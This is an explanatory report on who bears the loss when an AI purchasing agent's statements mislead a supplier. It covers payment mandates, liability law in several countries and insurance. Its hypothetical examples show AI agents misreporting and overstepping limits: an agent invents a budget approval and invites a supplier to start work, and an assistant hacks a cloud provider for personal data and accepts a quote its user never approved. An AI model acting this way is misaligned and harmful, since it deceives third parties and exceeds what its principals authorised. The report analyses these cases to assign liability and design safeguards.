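### What a signed mandate proves

None of these signals helps a counterparty that can't tell who sent them. Andrew Shikiar writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already negotiate terms for people, but that nobody can reliably confirm who is behind one. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards for secure sign-in.

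Payment companies are working on part of this problem with mandates, signed digital records of what a deployer has authorized an AI agent to do or buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026, it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance and released a new version that lets agents pay when no human is present (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

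Suppose the pump maker's purchasing manager wants an agent to buy 200 drill bits for at most €3,000 while she is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go through these steps:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what it may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers the budget and the means of payment.
2. The manager reads and approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software and not on a language model. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
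3. The agent finds a seller, which sends it a signed list of the goods and prices.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this one purchase. Each contains a hash of the seller's list, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anybody altered the list.
5. The seller checks the signatures, the fingerprint and the limits in the Checkout Mandate. The payment companies check the Payment Mandate. Both send back signed receipts.

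If the manager is present, she signs the closed mandates herself. The checks must run in ordinary code even if the seller also uses a language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agent Authorization* adds that a system must reject a mandate with a limit the system can't interpret. An example in that document authorizes the purchase of one pair of gold sneakers from one shop, for one hour.

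The seller also has to trust whoever vouches for the manager's approval. That can be an outside issuer, much as a bank vouches for a card, or the company that provides the agent. If the provider vouches for the approval, it must prevent the agent from using its signing key, or the agent could approve its own purchases.

Other projects deal with evidence of what the user approved. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard and Google that lets banks and merchants check a user's approval without relying on one company's private logs. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card specifications, has published a draft framework for agent payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies register a consumer's instructions and retrieve them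 before, during and after a payment.

### What a mandate leaves open

Mandates would have been useful in Davos, because the Swiss businessman could have asked Heyneman's agent for proof that it was allowed to spend 24,000 francs, and the agent would have had none. But the agent promised money rather than paying it, and AP2 only secures payments. The protocol does not stop an agent from making such a promise in an ordinary email.

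The toolmaker would have had a similar problem, partly because of timing. Under AP2, a seller always receives a closed mandate, which exists only once the list of goods and prices is final. The toolmaker needed reassurance several days earlier, before it cut any steel.

Even a mandate that arrived in time would prove only permission to buy, not an obligation. Management could authorize the agent to spend €500,000 on tools on Monday and lose interest on Wednesday, as in version B. Nor would a mandate show whether the other sentences in the chat were true. It could nearly confirm that someone had approved a budget, but AP2 puts the budget in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies and not to the seller. This is sensible, because a seller that knew the buyer's limit would ask for the full amount.

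A valid signature also doesn't establish that the person who signed had the power to commit the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent protocols in general can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper proposes a public register that would link every agent to an identified legal person, with rules that software checks each time the agent acts. The register would help the toolmaker find somebody to sue, but it wouldn't show whether that company intended to sign.

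The current version of AP2 defines only checkout and payment mandates, but it allows others to define new types, so someone could design one for the period before a contract. A "start-work mandate" might record that the pump maker will reimburse the toolmaker's documented costs up to €20,000 if it doesn't sign by Friday. The purchasing manager would approve the mandate on a trusted surface, a hash would tie it to the toolmaker's quotation, and the toolmaker's system would check it before ordering steel. This would put the reimbursement agreement from the table in a form that software can verify in a second.

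The rules for agents' conversations with businesses are at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, are developing an open standard for these conversations.

### What the agent should do before it writes

Without waiting for a standard, a deployer can start by making its agent distinguish between facts, forecasts and promises, because a false statement of fact can be a misrepresentation and a promise can support a claim of promissory estoppel. It is much safer to give an honest forecast with its reasons, such as "We expect to sign on Friday because only one signature is missing."

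Factual claims about budgets and approvals should come from the company's records. In the safest design, the model may decide to mention the budget, but ordinary code looks up the status and inserts the wording, so the supplier can't receive a message that calls a "pending" budget "approved". In version A, this would have prevented the false statement. If the record were wrong, the design would still help the pump maker show that it had taken care, as it would have to do in Germany. Filters are weaker because one that blocks the word "approved" won't catch "You have the green light from our side."

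A human should approve any message that invites the other side to spend money. The words "Please start" create more legal risk than the rest of the agent's message. They make the toolmaker's reliance foreseeable, support a claim for requested work and help make the contract look certain to a German court. The person approving the message can judge whether the company wants to take that risk.

Finally, the system should send a correction when the facts change. To do that, it has to store the source of each statement and who received it. If management withdraws the budget on Wednesday, the system can find every supplier that was told the budget was approved and write to them within a minute. English law may require such a correction, and in France a prompt notice may remove the fault altogether.

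In version A, an agent built this way might have written:

> Our finance system shows that this budget is still awaiting approval. The purchasing manager expects a decision on Thursday, and the budget could be approved or rejected. Please don't start work or turn down other jobs for us yet. We will write to you as soon as the status changes.

The toolmaker loses nothing by believing this message. It can take the €25,000 job, or wait until Thursday if it prefers. In version B, the agent could have given a stronger signal:

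> Management approved the budget for these tools on Monday, and our finance system still showed it as approved at 9:40 today. We plan to sign on Friday, but we have no obligation to buy before then. If you start now and we don't sign, we will reimburse your documented costs up to €20,000. Our purchasing manager has approved this offer, and her signed confirmation is attached.

If management then changes its mind, the toolmaker has a simple contract claim for up to €20,000, and the outcome depends much less on which country's law applies. The toolmaker also knows in advance that it can safely build the €12,000 prototype, but that spending the full €80,000 would put €60,000 of its own money at risk. The offer doesn't cover other work the toolmaker might turn down, so a toolmaker that has to reserve its machines should ask for a separate fee. Like RTS, it should also check whether "costs" includes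 its engineers' time.

### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao would turn several of these measures into a legal duty. Under the proposed Reasonable Agent standard, a developer takes reasonable care if its AI agent's design enforces the norms people follow when they plan together. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that in real cooperation each person's plans fit with the other's, each responds to what the other does, and both know what they are trying to achieve.

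Under the standard, an agent must describe an action and get confirmation before taking it if the action is irreversible, affects outsiders, or has serious financial or legal consequences. When someone might rely on its advice for an important decision, the agent must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During a long task, it must periodically check that it is still doing what the user wants. The company that controls the records must keep logs in which any tampering can be detected. If the logs are missing or selective, a court may hold that against the company.

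Yao wrote mainly with the agent's own user in mind, but the parts also apply to a negotiation. Confirmation would have stopped the "Please start" message, and showing the source would have revealed that there was no approval. A periodic check would have caught the agent that kept sending reminders about Friday's signing after the managers had canceled the project.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or connecting to a network. Yao observes that these controls respond to technical risk and asks whether they would also respond to legal risk. Sending messages is a negotiating agent's normal job, so a control that approves or blocks whole actions would let "The budget is approved" through. The control has to examine the wording of each message to catch the legal risk.

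Under this standard, a developer would still be responsible for some of what an agent did after its user knowingly switched it to an autonomous mode. A user who lets an agent send replies without review has not agreed to let it invent facts about other people.

One advantage of the standard is that a court can apply it by checking whether the design includes the confirmation step, without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. But a confirmation step can have very little effect. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving everything, that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm them, and that nobody has yet tested the proposal in experiments. If the pump maker's manager had to approve all 2,000 messages to the 40 toolmakers and spent 30 seconds on each, she would need almost 17 hours, and she would soon stop reading them. If she had to approve only invitations to start work,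 and the pump maker wanted one toolmaker, she might see one request in the month.

### Keeping the agent's reasoning out of the contract

While Yao wants better records, Hoffman's draft clause would limit what lawyers can do with them in disputes over contracts that AI agents conclude.

The clause makes the signed order the complete agreement, replacing all earlier communications, including those between the agents. Prompts, settings, logs and reasoning traces are not terms of the contract. Both sides declare that they haven't relied on any explanation of why an agent proposed or accepted something, and they waive any claims based on one. They agree not to use the agents' internal records to change or interpret the terms. If a court admits the records anyway, they are to carry no weight in interpreting the contract.

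The exceptions cover fraud, disputes about an agent's authority, intentional misrepresentation, proof that the order is genuine, and claims that the law doesn't let people waive. The records also remain available when a court orders a party to produce them.

The exceptions do not include negligent misrepresentation, the most likely claim in version A. A claimant could argue that the clause mainly restricts using records to interpret the contract, whereas it wants them to show that the agent had read "pending" before it wrote "approved". That argument is reasonable but might fail, so a supplier offered this clause should ask to add negligence to the exceptions. It should be especially careful if the clause appears in an early document, such as a reimbursement agreement, because it would be giving up evidence before knowing whether it will need it.

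Under the rule about the complete agreement, if the pump maker's agent promises in the chat to pay within ten days but the signed order allows 60, the 60-day term applies. Agents make many small promises while negotiating, so a person or a program has to copy the important ones into the final text.

### Would disclaimers destroy the trust that makes agents useful?

Suppliers would probably ignore the agent and call a human if a cautious deployer instead put "Nothing this agent writes is binding, and you may not rely on it" under every message. The company would then have little reason to use the agent.

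The objection holds for disclaimers that cover facts. If suppliers can't trust what the agent writes about drawings, quantities or budgets, they will do nothing until the contract is signed, and both sides will lose the benefit of early preparation. Such a disclaimer may not protect the deployer anyway, because an English court can disregard it if it is unreasonable.

A disclaimer that covers only commitment undermines trust much less than one that covers everything an agent says. English businesses have long negotiated "subject to contract" and still been able to believe each other. The phrase means that the deal isn't binding yet, but the other side can still rely on the facts. An agent can do the same by writing, "You can rely on these measurements, but we haven't decided to buy."

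Disclaimers can also make stronger signals easier to notice. If 39 buyers' agents write that nothing is binding and the fortieth offers to reimburse €20,000, the toolmaker knows whose work to start first. How far suppliers would behave this way is unknown. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 56 percent of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorize a payment. Those figures suggest that trust falls as the stakes rise, but they concern people's trust in their own agents, not in the other side's.

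Clear signals expose the deployer to more liability. If the pump maker's agent falsely writes that the finance system showed the budget as approved at 9:40, the toolmaker's reliance looks more reasonable than if the agent had been vague. A company concerned only with avoiding lawsuits will therefore prefer vagueness, but one that needs its suppliers to start early has a reason to accept the risk, which it can reduce by checking the record before each message.

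## How is the loss shared among deployer, developer and insurer?

Suppose the toolmaker wins in version A and the pump maker pays it €105,000. The pump maker will want someone else to cover the bill, since its agent made up the budget approval. It can try the developer that supplied the agent, then its own insurer.

In version B, where the deployer's own managers changed their minds, the deployer has little hope of recovering its loss from the developer or the insurer. A software supplier doesn't guarantee that its customers will go through with their plans, and insurers are reluctant to pay for a deliberate business decision. The rest of this section therefore deals mainly with version A.

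### What the supply contract gives back

The pump maker would have a good claim if the developer had warranted (promised in the contract) that the agent reports budgets only as the finance system shows them. Developers seldom promise anything so specific. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers typically provide such software "as is" unless the customer negotiates hard, and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Many contracts also include a term that the customer shouldn't rely on the output, and the law firm thinks this term extends to an agent's actions.

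An indemnity would suit the pump maker even better. It is a promise to cover a particular kind of loss, often a third party's claim, and the customer usually doesn't have to prove that the supplier broke the contract. But suppliers tend to limit their indemnities to intellectual property claims and often exclude liability for other third-party claims.

If the pump maker gets past these terms, a liability cap will probably limit what it can recover. Clifford Chance reports that contracts typically limit the supplier's total liability to the fees the customer paid, and exclude lost profits and indirect losses. If the pump maker pays €18,000 a year for the agent and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most €18,000 and bears the other €87,000 itself.

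Courts don't always enforce liability caps. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error led an English council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The council lost more than £1 million, but the contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts held the cap unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the contract price because two experienced businesses had negotiated the deal. The Act generally doesn't protect a foreign customer whose contract falls under English law only because the parties chose it.

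German courts review standard terms between businesses more strictly than American courts do, and usually won't let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence. American courts mostly enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions such as fraud. A pump maker that bought a standard subscription online should therefore expect to bear most of the loss, though its chances of recovering money depend on the governing law.

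The pump maker may also struggle to prove what went wrong. Clifford Chance warns that many contracts give the customer no right to the agent's logs or to the supplier's help in an investigation. In Germany, the pump maker needs the same evidence to show the toolmaker that it took care, so lacking it could hurt the pump maker in both disputes. Clifford Chance thinks customers who spend a lot on a custom agent may be able to negotiate higher caps, wider indemnities and access to records. It expects standard terms to improve over time, as they did for earlier online software.

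### Can the toolmaker sue the developer directly?

The toolmaker might prefer to sue the developer if the pump maker has less money or has gone out of business. The toolmaker has no contract with the developer, so it would normally need a claim in tort.

The main difficulty is that the toolmaker suffered pure economic loss, meaning it lost money without any injury to a person or damage to property. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that American negligence law sometimes limits recovery for such losses and that product liability law consistently does. Without such limits, a developer could owe money to everyone who lost a deal because of something its model wrote.

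The toolmaker could argue that the developer assumed responsibility for the statement, as in *Hedley Byrne*. But the developer didn't write to the toolmaker, had probably never heard of it and knew nothing about the pump maker's budget. The argument would be stronger if the developer had advertised that its purchasing agents state only verified budgets and the toolmaker had relied on that claim.

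In England, a defendant that has paid damages can claim a contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. If the developer is not liable to the toolmaker, the pump maker cannot claim a contribution from the developer and must rely on the supply contract.

French law is more generous to outsiders, because the country's highest court lets someone who is not party to a contract sue in tort if a breach of it caused their loss. The toolmaker could therefore rely on the developer's breach of its contract with the pump maker. In July 2024, however, the court held that the defendant can also invoke the contract's limits on liability against the outsider. The toolmaker might then recover no more than the pump maker could, perhaps €18,000.

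### The new European product liability rules

Under product liability, the toolmaker would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The EU's revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A substantial software update can count as a new product, so an older agent might later come under the new rules.

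Parts of the directive seem well suited to AI agents. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, even if it lists every imaginable side effect in a warning. If a company builds a defective component into its product, an injured person can sue the maker of the product or the maker of the component. This could allow a claim against both the company that sold the agent and the one that trained the model.

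The directive compensates only natural persons, so none of this helps the toolmaker, which is a company. A self-employed toolmaker wouldn't do much better, because the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, state that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. They also define a defect by a lack of safety, not by whether the product is fit for its use, and an agent that misreports budgets is more unreliable than unsafe. If the agent had instead deleted an employee's private photos, the employee could claim the cost of recovering them.

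The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), it would have strengthened claimants' procedural protection, but in February 2025 the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025.

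The toolmaker lost less by this than it might seem. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and an ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't one. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. But national law would still have decided whether anyone had to compensate purely financial loss. Baker McKenzie (2026) confirms that national tort law now generally governs fault-based claims over AI.

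### Who could have prevented the invented approval?

Scholars and public bodies have suggested other ways to divide such losses. Kolt doubts that they should be divided mainly by blame, because every company involved can say that the agent acted autonomously. The ordinary law of agency could make this worse, because if companies are liable only for agents they control, they have a reason to control them less.

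Kolt would instead consider how well each company could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. A court could assess prevention by looking at who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design or operation. In version A, only the pump maker could give the agent access to its finance system. But the developer could have designed the agent to say nothing about budgets without that access, which would have protected the suppliers of all its customers. Both companies would therefore pay something. The developer's share should be larger if it told nobody that its own tests had shown the agent inventing approvals.

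Dividing the loss according to each party's resources is harder to defend when both are solvent companies. A wealthy developer would pay more than a small one for the same mistake, even if the wealthy developer had done more to prevent it.

Kolt also considers a higher standard of care for specialized agents. A developer that sells a purchasing agent should know that suppliers ask about budgets, whereas the developer of a general assistant may never have thought about it. Kolt warns that such a standard might discourage large developers from building specialized agents and leave them to companies with less money for safety.

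Herbosch distinguishes between people who choose to use an AI agent and people affected by someone else's choice. The pump maker chose its agent and can decide how far to trust it. Denying deployers any claim against developers would make them careful, but they can guard only against risks they understand. Developers should therefore have to inform their customers properly, and should bear more of the loss when a system is too complex for customers to judge. A deployer's own carelessness should reduce its claim.

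Herbosch thinks outsiders should have a claim against both the deployer and the developer, and that the deployer's share should rise with its knowledge of the agent's limits. Suppose the developer's manual contains the warning, "Without a connection to your finance system, the agent may report approvals that don't exist." A pump maker that read this and ignored it should bear most of the €105,000 loss. If the developer's salesperson had instead assured the pump maker that the agent never invents facts, the developer should bear most of it.

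Herbosch sees no point in leaving the loss with outsiders such as a patient whose doctor uses AI to read scans or a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car, because they can do little to avoid the harm. The toolmaker is only partly like them, since it chose to start work. Its argument for a claim against both companies is therefore strongest when it had no way to check the message.

### Singapore's discussion paper

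The most detailed attempt to divide responsibility is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It records discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

Most of the group thought that existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, but that claimants would find it difficult to prove which company was at fault. The group compared what each one controls. For the invented approval, the comparison might look like this:

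| Company | What it controls | When it would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and general safety tests | It knew the model often invents facts and didn't disclose this |
| Tool provider | The connection to the finance system | The connection returned "approved" for a pending budget |
| Agent builder | Instructions, checks and approval steps | It let the agent discuss budgets without looking them up |
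| Pump maker | Access to its records, permissions and monitoring | It didn't connect the records, or ignored earlier complaints |

One company may fill several of these roles. If every company involved took reasonable care, the toolmaker may recover nothing under a rule based on fault.

The group considered strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, as an alternative. Several companies could be liable together, and one of them would pay the victim first and then recover shares from the others. The toolmaker would get its €105,000 from the pump maker without investigating anyone's training data, and the companies would argue among themselves about how to divide the loss. This would help the pump maker only if the law overrode the cap in its supply contract.

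Some members objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike and exposes them to losses they can't estimate. Others replied that a company that releases an unpredictable agent knows it is unpredictable. As a compromise, the group mentioned capping the amount of liability or limiting it to people close to the agent's action. The toolmaker received the message directly, so it might recover under the second limit, while a steel supplier that lost an order from the toolmaker might not.

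IMDA lists several factors for actions that nobody could foresee, including what the companies disclosed and disclaimed, who had insurance, who gained from the agent and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. An invented budget approval probably doesn't count as unforeseeable. Under negligence law, generally only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and it is very foreseeable that a supplier would waste money because of a false assurance.

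### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute began work on principles for AI liability in October 2024 and was still producing preliminary drafts in May 2026. Unlike a restatement, such principles are mainly for legislatures, agencies and private organizations, although courts can use them where little law exists. Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026) reports that the topics include how to divide liability among model developers, companies that integrate AI into products, deployers and users.

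The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI would not help the toolmaker for now, because it covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A court could still borrow the project's ideas about careful testing and monitoring, but it would first have to find a duty to protect the toolmaker from financial loss.

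*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination suits over important decisions influenced by an automated system. Under a similar rule, the developer in version A might pay 30 percent, or €31,500, and the pump maker the remaining €73,500.

### When a consumer's own agent promises too much

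Private users can't negotiate their supply contracts. IMDA illustrates this with an invented user, Alice, whose terms of use make her responsible for everything her AI assistant does. She tells it to ask before it does anything important. One night it hacks a cloud provider to get the personal data it needs to sign her up for a popular class. Its written reasoning shows that it would have asked her, but she was asleep and the class was filling up.

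The Singapore group suggested judging the assistant's user by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. It doubted that such a person should have to watch the assistant constantly, since that would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

Suppose Alice's assistant instead tells a carpenter, "Alice accepts your quote for the bookcase. Please order the oak," and the carpenter spends €900. Alice had asked only for quotes. The carpenter has a good argument that the message counts as hers, and she, not the carpenter, chose to use the assistant. But she may have a better claim against the assistant's developer than a business would. In the UK, digital content that a consumer pays for must match its description, and the seller can't exclude that duty. An assistant advertised as asking before every purchase doesn't match its description if it orders a bookcase without asking. Consumer law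 in the UK and the EU also lets courts disregard unfair terms, so Alice could challenge a clause that makes her pay even when the assistant ignores her instructions.

Sometimes Alice can cancel. Consumers in the EU and the UK usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase from a business without giving a reason. If the assistant had ordered a standard bookcase from a shop, she could cancel and the shop would bear most of the cost. The right doesn't cover goods made to order, so it wouldn't release her from a contract for the carpenter's bookcase.

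Few people would sue a software company over €900, so the Singapore group suggested studying simpler procedures for consumer disputes, and also record-keeping duties and presumptions that would make fault easier to prove.

### When the deployer can't pay

If the pump maker is insolvent, the toolmaker shares what is left with the other creditors. If they receive 10 cents on the euro, the toolmaker gets €10,500 for its €105,000 claim. The pump maker's claim against the developer is one of the insolvent company's assets, so any money from it normally goes to all the creditors.

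A liability insurance policy is more useful. Under a 2010 English statute, a claimant can take over an insolvent company's rights against its liability insurer, and French law lets victims sue the insurer directly even if the company is solvent. But the toolmaker can recover only what the policy covers, and the policy's exclusions and limits generally still apply.

Kolt's criterion of resources makes more sense here, because it points to a developer that can pay when the deployer can't. The Singapore group likewise considered using financial strength to decide which company pays first. But if developers always covered their customers' debts, a deployer could run its agents through a subsidiary with no assets and stop worrying about false statements. Developers would probably respond by requiring their customers to have insurance.

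Herbosch suggests compulsory insurance or public subsidies to spread part of the loss, because AI can benefit people who don't pay for it. Safer cars, for example, protect other road users. This argument is weaker for purchasing agents, since most of the savings go to the companies that use them.

### What does insurance cover?

A company may have several liability policies and still have no cover for an invented budget approval. The wording varies, but the usual position is roughly as follows:

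| Policy | What it usually covers | Would it pay for version A? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation | Probably not, because the toolmaker lost only money |
| Professional liability | Mistakes in services the company provides to clients | Probably not for a buyer of tools, but perhaps for a purchasing consultant |
| Cyber | Hacking and data breaches | Only if somebody had tampered with the agent |
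| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers, and sometimes the company | Perhaps, if the claim concerns poor supervision |

The toolmaker's own trade credit insurance wouldn't cover the loss either. It insures against customers not paying what they owe under a contract, and the toolmaker never had a contract.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove claims over generative AI from general liability policies. These clauses make little difference to the pump maker, whose general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid anyway. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that matters more. It applies to almost any use of AI and is meant for professional liability and directors' and officers' policies, the two in the table most likely to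 pay for a loss caused by a false statement.

One reason for this caution is that many companies use the same few models. If an update caused the agents of 5,000 insured companies to start inventing approvals, and each company faced a claim for €100,000, the insurers would owe €500 million at once. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project, raises a related objection to strict liability. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that its supporters overlook the extent to which wider liability would increase the cost of compensating people through insurance.

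Some insurers sell dedicated AI liability cover. Yao points to new products from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has offered a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. What such a policy covers depends on how it measures performance. A policy that pays only when an agent's accuracy falls from 95 percent to below 90 won't cover a loss caused by one false message from an agent that is still 95 percent accurate.

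Suppose the pump maker has a policy that does cover the message, with a deductible of €25,000. The insurer pays the other €80,000 and normally takes over the pump maker's claim against the developer (subrogation). The cap still limits that claim. If the insurer recovers the full €18,000 and keeps it, the insurer bears €62,000 of the loss, the pump maker €25,000 and the developer €18,000.

Yao warns that insurance can make a deployer less careful, because somebody else pays for most of its mistakes. An insurer can reduce that risk by refusing to cover an agent that discusses budgets without access to the finance system, or by charging a higher premium. The pump maker would then have a reason to spend €6,000 on connecting its agent to the finance system before any supplier had lost money.
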